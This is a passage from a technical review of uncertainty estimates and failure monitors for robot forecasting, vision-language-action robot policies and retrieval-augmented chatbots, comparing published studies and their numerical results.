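In Baral's example, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.30 metres, the speed error 0.20 metres per second, and the forecast looks 3 seconds ahead. A system that assumes independence sets ρ to zero and gets a variance of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. Its 95% interval extends about 1.31 metres to either side of the forecast. The last term of the formula is 0.36ρ, so the true variance can be much larger or smaller:

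| Correlation | True variance | True standard deviation | Share of obstacles inside the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.126 | 0.35 m | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.67 m | 95% |
| +0.9 | 0.774 | 0.88 m | 86.5% |

The last column follows from the ratio of the assumed to the true standard deviation. At +0.9, the interval extends only 1.96 × 0.67 / 0.88 = 1.49 true standard deviations from the centre, and a normally distributed error falls within that range 86.5% of the time. Baral's simulation of 300,000 forecasts matched the formula.

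The modules stayed calibrated in every row of the table, with coverage within 0.06 percentage points of 95%. A monitor of their uncertainty would have shown 0.30 and 0.20 in every row, so no alarm threshold on those values could have distinguished the rows.

### Collisions and stops

Baral then used the forecast to control a simulated robot. The robot drives 6 metres in a straight line while an obstacle crosses its path. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot makes a new forecast and moves on only if the predicted collision risk is below 5%. Otherwise it stops and tries again. Each setting had 30,000 trials, with the same obstacles and errors for every method. The "correct" forecast below uses the true correlation.

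| Correlation | Forecast | Collisions per 10,000 trials | Average steps spent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Assumes independence | 1.7 | 10.89 |
| −0.9 | Correct | 164.0 | 6.74 |
| 0 | Either | 25.7 | 12.02 |
| +0.9 | Assumes independence | 39.7 | 12.40 |
| +0.9 | Correct | 8.7 | 14.92 |

At a correlation of +0.9, ignoring the correlation made collisions 4.6 times as frequent. In a separate test, however, the Brier score of the predicted risk was 0.118 with assumed independence and 0.115 with the correct forecast, a difference that an engineer comparing only those two scores might well have ignored.

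The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate of 8.7 per 10,000 is based on only 26 collisions. When Baral repeated the setting with new random numbers, the rates were 43.3 and 11.7, a ratio of 3.7. The effect had the same direction in this repeat and with risk limits of 1% and 10%.

### Why the correct forecast can collide more often

At −0.9, replacing a wrong forecast with a correct one raised collisions from 1.7 to 164.0. This happened because the planner accepts a fixed level of risk, and a sharper forecast lets it go closer to the obstacle before reaching that level.

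Suppose the robot is about to cross and will collide if the obstacle is within 0.3 metres of the crossing point. With the correct standard deviation of 0.35 metres, the predicted risk falls to 5% once the forecast puts the obstacle 0.88 metres away. With the assumed 0.67 metres, the robot waits until the forecast distance is 1.36 metres, where the true risk is only about 0.14%. The wrong forecast adds an unintended safety margin, so the robot stands still more often. At +0.9, a distance of 1.36 metres is too close, because the true risk is about 8.5%.

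Calibration is therefore different from safety. Of the three correlations, the correct forecast led to the most collisions at the one where the obstacle was most predictable. Even there, the robot collided in 1.64% of trials, while its planner allowed a risk of almost 5% at a single step. If 1.64% is too many, the sensible remedy is a stricter limit. At +0.9, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% cut collisions with the correct forecast from 11.7 to 1.7 per 10,000. At −0.9, the correct forecast with a 1% limit stopped the robot for 8.52 steps on average, still fewer than the 10.81 with assumed independence and a 5% limit. Baral gives no collision count for that stricter setting, so it isn't clear how much of the accidental safety from assuming independence it would recover.

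Exaggerating the uncertainty doesn't always make a robot cautious either. Satellite operators call this problem a "diluted" collision probability, which Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe as a source of false safety. When the positions are very uncertain, the probability spreads over such a large area that little of it falls where the collision would happen. In the crossing example, a standard deviation above about 4.8 metres would bring the predicted risk under 5%, and the robot would drive on, even if the forecast put the obstacle exactly on the crossing point.

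### Do the errors of real modules depend on each other?

Baral's simulation is built to follow the formula, so it can show how large the effect may be but not how often it occurs. It has two modules, normally distributed errors and a preset correlation. It also draws new errors at every step, whereas a real speed estimate may be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, which would make frequent replanning less useful. Many robots avoid the problem by using a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that estimates position and speed jointly and keeps the correlation term. The danger arises when separate teams build modules that pass on only their own uncertainty.

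Position and speed errors can easily be strongly correlated, though. One simple way to get a speed is to subtract two successive positions and divide by the time between them. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) points out that the speed labels in driving data are calculated this way, so a position error of 0.5 metres can become a speed error of 1 metre per second when frames are half a second apart. If the two position errors are independent and equally large, the speed error has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the error of the latest position. With Baral's standard deviations, the "95%" interval would then cover about 88%.

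The correlation can also be negative, as it is between the same speed error and the error of the earlier position (about −0.71). If the position module reported one frame late and the system started its forecast from that older position, the "95%" interval would contain the true position about 99.7% of the time.

Camera and lidar detectors also tend to miss the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector, which measures distance with laser pulses, on the same recorded drives. Of 187,544 labelled objects, the camera detector missed 53.6% and the lidar detector 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of the objects, but both missed 31.2%. Part of the excess arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors, but even within 10 metres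 both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, against an expected 2.9%. A monitor that checks for disagreement between the two detectors would raise no alarm for the objects both missed.

Separate training doesn't remove the dependence either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, and even the most diverse had an error correlation of nearly 0.60. At that correlation, two networks that each fail on 1% of images fail together on about 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate for independent networks. The images came from simple academic test sets, so the figure may not carry over to road scenes.

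In an extreme case from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one copy of a language model handed its work to another, and both copies failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Some of these joint failures may be mistakes passed from the first copy to the second, but the association between their failures weakened significantly when a different model took the second role, which suggests that the copies also shared blind spots.

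The closest real counterpart to Baral's collision forecast comes from spaceflight and involves no machine learning. *Effect of Cross-Correlation of Orbital Error on Probability of Collision Determination*, by Casali, Hall and colleagues, examines pairs of satellites on close approach. The position forecasts for both satellites depend on the same forecast of upper-atmosphere density, but the standard calculation treats the errors in the two position forecasts as independent. Accounting for the shared error changed the collision probability by a factor of two or more in about a third of the about 250 approaches with strong drag.

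The change was usually downwards because a collision depends on the difference between the two satellites' positions, and an error that pushes both the same way partly cancels out. Baral's forecast adds the errors, so a shared error makes the total error larger. The effect of the correlation therefore depends on what the next module does with the two estimates.

### Three remedies and what they cost

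The most direct remedy is to log both modules' errors at the same moments and estimate their correlation. With 1,000 such pairs, Baral's system reached 95.2% to 95.3% coverage at both extreme correlations. With 250 pairs, coverage was within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of repetitions. This is little data for machine learning, but measuring the errors requires knowing the true position and speed at each moment, and the correlation may differ between conditions such as rain and sunshine.

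The estimate also worked well because the simulated errors had the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a reliability guarantee based on a fitted model of dependence can fail if the model has the wrong form. More data then narrows the confidence interval around a wrong value, with no visible sign of the error.

The forecast variance can never exceed (σₚ + Hσᵥ)², which is 0.81 in the example, so engineers can use this worst-case bound without joint data. With a correlation of +0.9, the robot using the bound had 7.3 collisions per 10,000 and stopped about as often as with the correct forecast. At −0.9 it had no collisions but spent 14.33 steps stopped instead of 6.74. Engineers who know a narrower range for the correlation can use a tighter bound. If the correlation lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the variance lies between 0.27 and 0.63.

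When two modules estimate the same quantity, such as two trackers following one car, the usual cautious way to combine their estimates is *covariance intersection*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it when the correlation between the estimates is unknown. For two equally uncertain estimates of a single number, covariance intersection gives the combined estimate the same variance as either one, while assuming independence would halve that variance. The second tracker therefore doesn't reduce the reported uncertainty, even if the two really are independent.

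Worst-case bounds weaken quickly as a chain grows. Suppose a system needs all four of its modules to succeed, and each succeeds 75% of the time. If the modules fail independently, the system succeeds 32% of the time. Without that assumption, the guaranteed success rate is zero, because each module could fail on a different quarter of the cases. For a real four-stage chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a 25% success rate by measuring how often stages succeeded together, and 41% with more detailed measurements of this kind.

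The remaining option is to calibrate the final forecast and ignore how the modules' errors combine. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares this option with the alternatives on photographs of building interiors. The upstream module estimates depth from a photograph, and the downstream module uses two depth maps to predict how much two views overlap. All the intervals below were meant to contain the true overlap 90% of the time.

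| Data used for calibration | Actual coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only, two methods | 20% and 28% | 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Whole system | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Each module separately, worst-case bound | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Each module separately, bound within groups of similar cases | 90.8% | 1.22 |

The downstream module's own calibration was nearly useless for the system, mainly because it did not account for wrong depth maps. The worst-case bound adds the change in the final output caused by upstream errors to the downstream error on perfect input. If each exceeds its limit at most 5% of the time, their sum exceeds the combined limit at most 10% of the time, regardless of how the two are related. Applying the bound within groups of similar cases recovered most of the lost precision, but with too many groups, each had too few examples and coverage fell below the target.

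Calibrating the whole system gave the narrowest interval that met the target, but it requires complete runs with known outcomes, and engineers should repeat it whenever they replace a module. Calibration also can't make a poor system informative. An overlap ratio lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 1.14 wide often includes most of the possible answers.

A robot can also check its final forecasts in use by counting how often an obstacle later turns up outside the 95% interval. In 200 independent forecasts from Baral's system, there should be about 10 such cases if the system's assumption is right, about 27 if the correlation is +0.9, and almost none if it is −0.9. Each result arrives 3 seconds after the forecast, too late to prevent a collision that the forecast missed. But the count can reveal that the planner is using the wrong uncertainty, which the modules' own reports cannot reveal.

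## Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions in robot manipulation

The robot in Baral's simulation had separate modules for an obstacle's position and speed. Many robot arms now run on a single network that turns camera images into movements, so there is no position estimate to check. Monitors for these networks mostly rely on two signals: how unfamiliar the scene is, and how much the robot's possible next movements differ. Researchers disagree on which signal is better and whether an alarm should require one or both.

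### From camera images to a short sequence of actions

A robot's *policy* is the network that chooses its actions. Engineers usually train it by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that also receives a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", so it can perform many tasks.

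SmolVLA is a small model of this kind, and Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, used it to compare signals from different depths. It works in four steps:

1. Encoders turn each input into vectors. The inputs are a picture of the workspace, a picture from a camera on the robot's wrist, the instruction and eight numbers for the state of the arm.
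2. A transformer mixes these vectors. The vector for the word "bowl" can then depend on whether the picture contains a bowl.
3. An action generator starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps.
4. The result is a *chunk* of 50 successive actions, each made up of seven numbers.

The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and generates the next chunk. Different starting noise can give a different chunk for the same pictures, so a monitor can generate several chunks and compare them.

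| Where to read the signal | Typical signal | Example of what it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each input, before mixing | Distance from training inputs | A blacked-out camera |
| Mixed vectors | Distance from training vectors | An instruction that doesn't fit the scene |
| Action generator | Distance from training vectors | An unusual internal state while the actions take shape |
| Sampled actions | Entropy, or a mismatch with the previous chunk | No settled plan |

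In most of the experiments below, a run fails if the robot has not finished its task when time runs out, for example because it knocked a block off the table or hovered above the block until the end.

### An alarm that requires both signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain at the same time, much like the best rejection strategy for speech transcripts.

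FIPER measures novelty by *random network distillation*. Engineers give one network, g, random weights and never train it. They then train another network, f, to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. For an observation with internal representation o, the score is

novelty = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

which is the length of the difference between the two outputs. Because g's outputs are arbitrary, f can match them reliably only near the observations it trained on. Both networks work from the policy's own image features. A version that used raw images did significantly worse, probably because the policy's encoder discards details that don't matter for the task.

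For the actions, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks from the policy, depending on the task. It divides space into small cells and, for each future step i, computes the share p of chunks that put the gripper in each cell:

action entropy = Σᵢ Hᵢ, with Hᵢ = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a robot often has several good options. Suppose half of the sampled chunks pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the entropy at that step is only 1 bit. If the chunks are instead spread evenly over 16 cells between those two points, many hit the obstacle. The standard deviation falls to about 6 cm, while the entropy rises to 4 bits.

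Policies often recover from a brief anomaly, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps. Without a window, the alarm went off in most successful runs. If the scores are instead added up from the start of the run, failed runs get larger totals because they last longer, and the monitor mostly detects failures by their length.

Römer and colleagues set the alarm limits from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Two of the three kinds of limit they tried are conformal, and bound the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run under familiar conditions. Requiring both signals preserves this bound, since the combined alarm can't go off more often than either signal alone. The third kind, which FIPER's main results use, treats each time step separately and has no such guarantee, because the chance of a false alarm somewhere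 in the run grows with each step.

### What each signal adds

The tests covered five tasks, each with its own policy. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks, the position of the target or the starting pose of the chair. The table gives the *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

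| Task | Test runs | Novelty alone | Action entropy alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
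| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, novelty detected 89% of the failures but also raised an alarm in 55% of the successful runs. Action entropy detected 92%, with 44% false alarms. Requiring both signals still detected 92% and cut false alarms to 35%, but warnings came later, after 30% of the maximum run time, compared with 18% for novelty and 25% for entropy.

The case for combining the signals is weaker than the averages suggest. In the 1,500 simulated runs, adding novelty to action entropy raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. Most of the average gain comes from the chair task, where the share of successful runs without a false alarm rose from 60% to 93%. That task had about 13 successful runs, so the increase represents four or five runs. The researchers also chose each method's window and type of limit based on its results on the same test runs, which inflates the results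 for every method.

Both scores distinguished failure from novelty alone to some extent. On average, they were higher in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under altered conditions.

The rope task shows why a monitor has to keep running after the robot starts moving. Some failures came from a rope that the experimenters had twisted around its own axis. The rope looked normal in the first pictures and sprang back towards its old shape only after the robot had put one end down.

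### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar combinations

FIPER reads novelty at one point in the policy. Keller and colleagues attached uncertainty *heads* at ten points in SmolVLA. A head is a small calculation that compares one of the policy's internal vectors with the vectors from its training demonstrations. If there were only one training vector, at distance d, the score would be

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ)

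where ℓ sets the scale of distance and λ is a small constant. The score is almost 0 at the training vector, about 0.63 at distance ℓ and about 0.98 at twice that distance. The full formula, the variance of a Gaussian process, takes all the training vectors into account together. It uses neither the demonstrated actions nor the outcome of any run.

Four heads each read one input before the transformer mixes the inputs, and four more read the same groups of vectors afterwards. Another two cover the whole observation, one at the end of the mixing stage and one inside the action generator. For comparison, the researchers measured the disagreement between two separately trained policies. This ensemble method needed almost 50 times as much computing time as the whole-observation head at the mixing stage.

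They then altered the starting observation in 17 ways and measured how well each score separated altered from normal starts of the same task. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Change | Best head before mixing | Whole observation, after mixing | Action generator | Two-policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
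| Mild noise on both pictures | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Heads before mixing are good at identifying which input is unfamiliar. When the wrist camera was blacked out, for example, only the wrist head reacted, so a robot could ask someone to check that camera. This selectivity is partly built in, since a head that reads only the instruction can't react to a picture. These heads also don't show how serious a change is. The instruction head detected a single typo in a minor word as easily as a translation into German.

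In the last row of the table, the instruction and the scene were each familiar from training, but the policy had never received them together. All four early heads stayed at chance, and combining their scores would not have helped, because each score was typical of a familiar input. In Baral's example, too, separate reports could not reveal how two errors were related. After mixing, the vectors for the instruction and the arm's state also depend on the picture, and the heads on these vectors detected the mismatch with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.99.

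Mixing inputs can also hide a signal. The head on the arm's state clearly detected the wrong gripper position, but the whole-observation head did not, probably because the state makes up only 8 of its 2,888 input values. Losing the signal is desirable for mild picture noise, which did not measurably reduce the robot's success.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a system that decides before the first movement whether a robot should act, reason further or refuse. Combined features again worked best, with a density model of the joined image and text vectors giving the most reliable signal. Text alone was insufficient.

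Once the robot is moving, an early head can react to a problem that started elsewhere. When Keller and colleagues replaced the instruction with one from another known task 100 steps into a run, the instruction head stayed at chance. The heads on the cameras and the arm rose to between 0.59 and 0.68, because the robot moved into positions that didn't match its training. An engineer who assumed from the camera alarm that the problem started in the cameras would have looked in the wrong place.

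### A benchmark that mostly tells tasks apart

Detecting a change is easier than predicting a failure. A common test of failure prediction uses LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. Researchers compute the average uncertainty for each task and check whether it is higher on tasks where the policy fails more often.

On this test, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.77 for the head at the mixing stage and 0.75 for the one in the action generator, the same as for two-policy disagreement. But Keller and colleagues also tried a score that only counted each task's training demonstrations, and its correlation with success was higher, at 0.82.

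The count of relevant demonstrations works because the policy starts with demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. It succeeds in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost never at the other seven. A score can therefore do very well by recognising which tasks the policy was trained on, even if it cannot tell which attempts at a given task will fail. Recognising those tasks is still useful in a new kitchen, where nobody has such a count, but it is much easier than predicting which attempts will fail.

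Every score predicted failure poorly within a task. After ten rounds of further training on randomly chosen demonstrations, the AUROC for failure was 0.61 for the head in the action generator, 0.57 for the head at the mixing stage and 0.55 for disagreement between two policies. Entropy-based scores were near or below chance.

Much of this weakness comes from the test itself. At that stage, 44% of the variance in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score based only on that position can predict. The starting positions within a task are also very similar.

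### When handing over to a stronger policy helps

A robot that expects to fail can ask for help. Keller and colleagues simulated this by letting a stronger policy take over the attempts with the highest uncertainty. They measured the benefit on a scale where 0 means choosing attempts at random and 1 means choosing them with perfect hindsight.

Across all ten tasks, the heads scored 0.50 and 0.51, disagreement between the two policies scored 0.48, and the demonstration count scored 0.52. When the researchers ranked attempts only against others at the same task, the best score was 0.11. Even a ranking based on how much the stronger policy had helped in one actual trial scored only 0.27 when tested against the benefit in other trials.

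A second experiment deliberately varied the conditions within each task, for example by rewording the instruction or covering part of the target. The head in the action generator now scored 0.46 within tasks, against 0.40 for two-policy disagreement, and it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79. The late signal was therefore informative when conditions varied within a task.

These conditions favoured the handover, because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with a blacked-out wrist camera, where the original policy always failed, and in 58% with a heavily reworded instruction, compared with 13% for the original. But when something partly covered the target, the stronger policy did worse than the original by 9 percentage points. In that case, an alarm that correctly flagged the unfamiliar input would still have led to a worse result.

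Keller and colleagues write that "unfamiliarity is not harm." Their score uses no data on outcomes and shrinks only when someone adds training data, so it measures how well the demonstrations cover a situation, not whether the policy will fail in it.

Still, the changes that a score detected more easily tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. There were large exceptions, though. Among the changes that the head in the action generator detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Certain changes to the scene lowered it by about 40 points, although the head detected them only moderately well.

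### An alarm from either signal

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also combines a distance with a signal from the actions, but raises an alarm when either one exceeds its limit. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the last layer of the action generator. For this computation, the generator always starts from the same noise, so that only the observation can change the distance.

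The action signal compares overlapping plans. If the robot carries out only the first part of each chunk, the rest of the old chunk covers the same moments as the beginning of the new one. The monitor measures the gap between the two plans and divides it by how far the arm is about to move. A gap of 4 cm counts as 2 when the arm is about to move 2 cm, and as 0.1 when it is about to move 40 cm. The monitor also smooths the result over time, since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason.

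The tests used two large policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks and in simulation. The action signal did well when the robot made jerky movements. The distance tended to do better when the robot repeated the same failed grasp, which can look consistent from one action chunk to the next.

Seligmann and colleagues' averages don't clearly support their conclusion that only the combination of the action signal and the distance is reliable across tasks. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better). With π0.5, the action signal alone averaged 0.83 on the real tasks and 0.75 in simulation, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for the combination. With X-VLA, the two scored about the same on the real tasks, and the action signal scored slightly higher in simulation (0.96 against 0.94). Adding the distance did produce earlier warnings for X-VLA in simulation,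 which is a better reason to include it.

### Disagreement after small changes to the policy

Sampled actions all come from the same network, so if it has learned something wrong, every sample can contain the same mistake. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore change the network instead of the noise. They make four copies of π0.5 with small random changes to the weights, give all of them the same starting noise and measure how much their actions differ from each other and from the original's. The idea is that training data constrain the policy's behaviour where they are plentiful, so small changes to the weights should have little effect there.

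They compared this signal with others on 6,000 simulated runs and 50 runs with a real arm. The simulated runs were in 12 groups, each with different changes to the position, surroundings or appearance of objects. The real arm had learned to put a green cup in a box and now had to do it with a black one.

| Signal | Average AUROC in simulation | AUROC on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement after changes to the weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
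| Action entropy | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 0.736 | 0.948 |

In simulation, changing the weights predicted failure better than sampling different noise in all 12 groups. It predicted failure better than action entropy in six groups and worse in the other six, so its higher average depends heavily on a few large differences. Novelty ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 across groups.

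On the real arm, novelty ranked first instead of last as a signal of failure, well ahead of the other signals. Lee and Har suggest that an unusual image more often indicates a problem when the robot performs a single, narrow task. That seems reasonable, although the test included only 20 failures, all with one cup.

The method needs no extra training, but it does require choosing the size of the weight changes, which Lee and Har did using runs that included failures. The best size was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real arm fell to 0.40, worse than chance.

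### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the policy's internal features from successful and failed runs. It reports that these features contain general information about success and failure, and that the detector also works on tasks it was not trained on. It tests three policies, in simulation and on real robots.

Unlike Keller's heads, SAFE learns which features accompany failure. The trained probe in the driving audit differed from the novelty scores in the same way. Seligmann and colleagues object that collecting failures is expensive and can be unsafe, and Lee and Har add that the collected failures may not include the ones a robot meets later. These are good reasons to want a method that doesn't train on failures, but they don't show that such a method predicts failure better. Neither study's main comparison includes a detector trained on failures.

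### Are the results comparable?

The studies differ on which signal best reveals failure risk. Römer and colleagues found action entropy more accurate than novelty. Seligmann and colleagues found that the consistency of successive plans was usually more accurate than distance. In Lee and Har's tests, changed weights gave the best average in simulation, while novelty gave the best result on a real arm. Keller and colleagues favoured distance measured inside the action generator.

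Most of this disagreement can't be settled from the published numbers. Results for action entropy range from near chance to excellent across the four studies, but the researchers used it differently. Römer and colleagues drew at least 30 chunks and tracked the score throughout the run. Lee and Har drew five, which limits the entropy at each step to about 2.3 bits. Keller and colleagues computed it only from the starting observation, before the robot could get into difficulty.

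The studies also use different measures. Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy at chosen alarm limits. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike the AUROC in the other two studies, depends on how often the policy fails.

Some monitors can't run on the robots used in other studies. For example, the plan-consistency signal compares overlapping action chunks, but Lee and Har's robots finish each chunk before generating the next, so their chunks don't overlap.

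Run length may also inflate some results, because Lee and Har score each run by its highest signal value. A failed run often continues until time runs out, which gives it more chances to reach a high value than a quick success. This affects all the signals in their comparison, so it matters less for the ranking than for the absolute numbers.

### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar scenes

The choice between requiring both signals and accepting either one matters whenever the signals disagree:

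| | Sampled actions agree | Sampled actions scatter |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | No alarm under either rule | Alarm only if one signal is enough |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | Alarm only if one signal is enough | Alarm under both rules |

The lower left corner contains many benign shifts, in which the robot handles a new scene with low action entropy. FIPER's rule avoids false alarms on these shifts, but it also misses the confident mistakes that fall in the same corner. For example, if someone moves a plate and every sampled chunk still puts the bowl where the plate used to be, the scene is unfamiliar but the action entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm.

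π0.5 made this kind of mistake in one of Lee and Har's simulated runs, where it picked up the bowl correctly and then placed it at the plate's old location. In the tests that moved the objects to be grasped, the policy failed 79% of the time. Action entropy had an AUROC of only 0.428, so the sampled actions were, if anything, more scattered in the successful runs. Changing the weights helped somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.640, so some of these mistakes were less stable than they appeared from the samples.

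DeepSORT had a related problem in the tracking experiments, where the dropout runs agreed because none of them detected anyone. Outputs from one network can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

Römer and colleagues compared the two rules. With a constant conformal limit, an alarm from either signal caught 93% of failures, while requiring both caught 59%. In about a third of the failures, only one signal exceeded its limit, or the two did so at different times. The either-signal rule also raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs, compared with 13% when both signals were required. With the looser limits of the main results, requiring both caught 91% of failures. Accepting either caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

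The better rule depends on how much harm a missed failure would do compared with a false alarm. Römer and colleagues recommend raising an alarm on either signal where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive. For a warehouse robot that occasionally misplaces a box, it is reasonable to wait for both signals.

Neither rule covers the upper left corner, where the scene looks familiar and the actions agree but the robot is doing the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model to monitor whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues point out that such a model can react only after the mistake is visible. The robot may still be able to move a misplaced bowl at that point, but it is too late to prevent a drop.

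## Retrieval scores and answer confidence in retrieval-augmented generation

In robot manipulation, the main early signal was the novelty of the scene, and the main late signal was how much the planned actions varied. In a chatbot that searches for information before answering, the similar signals are the search engine's scores and the language model's confidence. However, the search score measures how well a passage matches the question, not novelty.

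### From a question to an answer

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means giving a language model passages to read before it answers. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A *retriever* scores the passages in a collection against the query and returns the best few. A keyword retriever such as BM25 rewards shared words, especially rare ones. An embedding retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors and compares them.
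3. In some systems, a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the query and a passage together, puts the best candidates in a new order.
4. The language model receives the question and the top passages, and writes the answer.

Retrieval signals come from the second and third steps. An embedding retriever usually reports the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The gap between the top results' scores shows how clearly one passage stands out. A small gap can mean the retriever found nothing good or found several good passages.

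Generation-side signals come from the language model, which writes its answer in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability. The *perplexity* of an answer with N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A lower perplexity means more confidence. It is about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. A system can also generate ten answers to the same question, with some randomness, and count how many agree. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Bob Dylan" and "It was Bob Dylan" count as one. The model can also output its confidence as a number.

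### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a user asks who won the 2017 Nobel Prize in Literature. The right answer is Kazuo Ishiguro, and Bob Dylan won the year before. The table shows four things that could happen and the signals one would expect in each case.

| Passage | Answer | Retrieval score | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2017 prize, naming Ishiguro | Ishiguro | High, rightly | High, rightly |
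| On the 2017 prize, naming Ishiguro and the previous winner, Dylan | Dylan | High, misleading | Perhaps low, which reveals the error |
| On the 2016 prize, naming Dylan | Dylan | High, misleading | High, misleading |
| On the history of the Swedish Academy, naming no winners | Ishiguro, from the model's memory | Low, a false alarm | High, rightly |

When the model misreads a good passage, its sampled answers may differ, which lowers their agreement. If it misreads the passage the same way every time, agreement stays high, and only comparing the answer with the passage will reveal the error.

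The passage about the wrong year is harder to catch. It gets a high similarity score because it closely resembles the question, and the sampled answers agree because they all rely on it. Checking that the years match would help. Asking the model the same question without the passage would also help if the model can name Ishiguro from memory.

The misread passage and the wrong-year passage lead to the same wrong answer, but the first requires a fix to the language model and the second a fix to the search. An engineer can't determine which to fix from a signal that only marks the answer as doubtful.

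The experiment closest to the wrong-year case is in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026). As the share of misleading passages grew, two language models more often abandoned correct answers they could give from memory. Their confidence also rose, even when only some of the passages were misleading. The match isn't exact, because those passages contained misinformation, whereas the passage on the 2016 prize is true but answers a different question.

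### Answer certainty in the URAG benchmark

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured how retrieval changes a model's accuracy and certainty. They turned tasks from eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested eight RAG methods with the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. A conformal method kept every answer option the model considered likely enough, with the threshold set so that the kept options included the right answer about 90% of the time. A larger set of kept options indicates more uncertainty.

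In one test, they added ten random, irrelevant documents to the ten that the system had retrieved. These are the results for the simplest RAG method, with accuracy followed by the average number of options kept:

| Task | No documents | Retrieved documents | Irrelevant ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a message to a code change | 21%, 4.64 | 76%, 2.46 | 22%, 4.47 |
| Checking claims in a conversation | 47%, 2.55 | 72%, 2.05 | 47%, 2.36 |
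| Completing Python code | 88%, 1.66 | 86%, 1.69 | 85%, 1.64 |

For code changes, the uncertainty signal worked well, rising sharply as accuracy collapsed. For conversational claims, noisy documents brought accuracy back down to its level without retrieval, yet the model kept fewer options in its answer sets than it had without retrieval. This suggests unearned confidence but doesn't prove it, because the sets still contained the right answer about 90% of the time.

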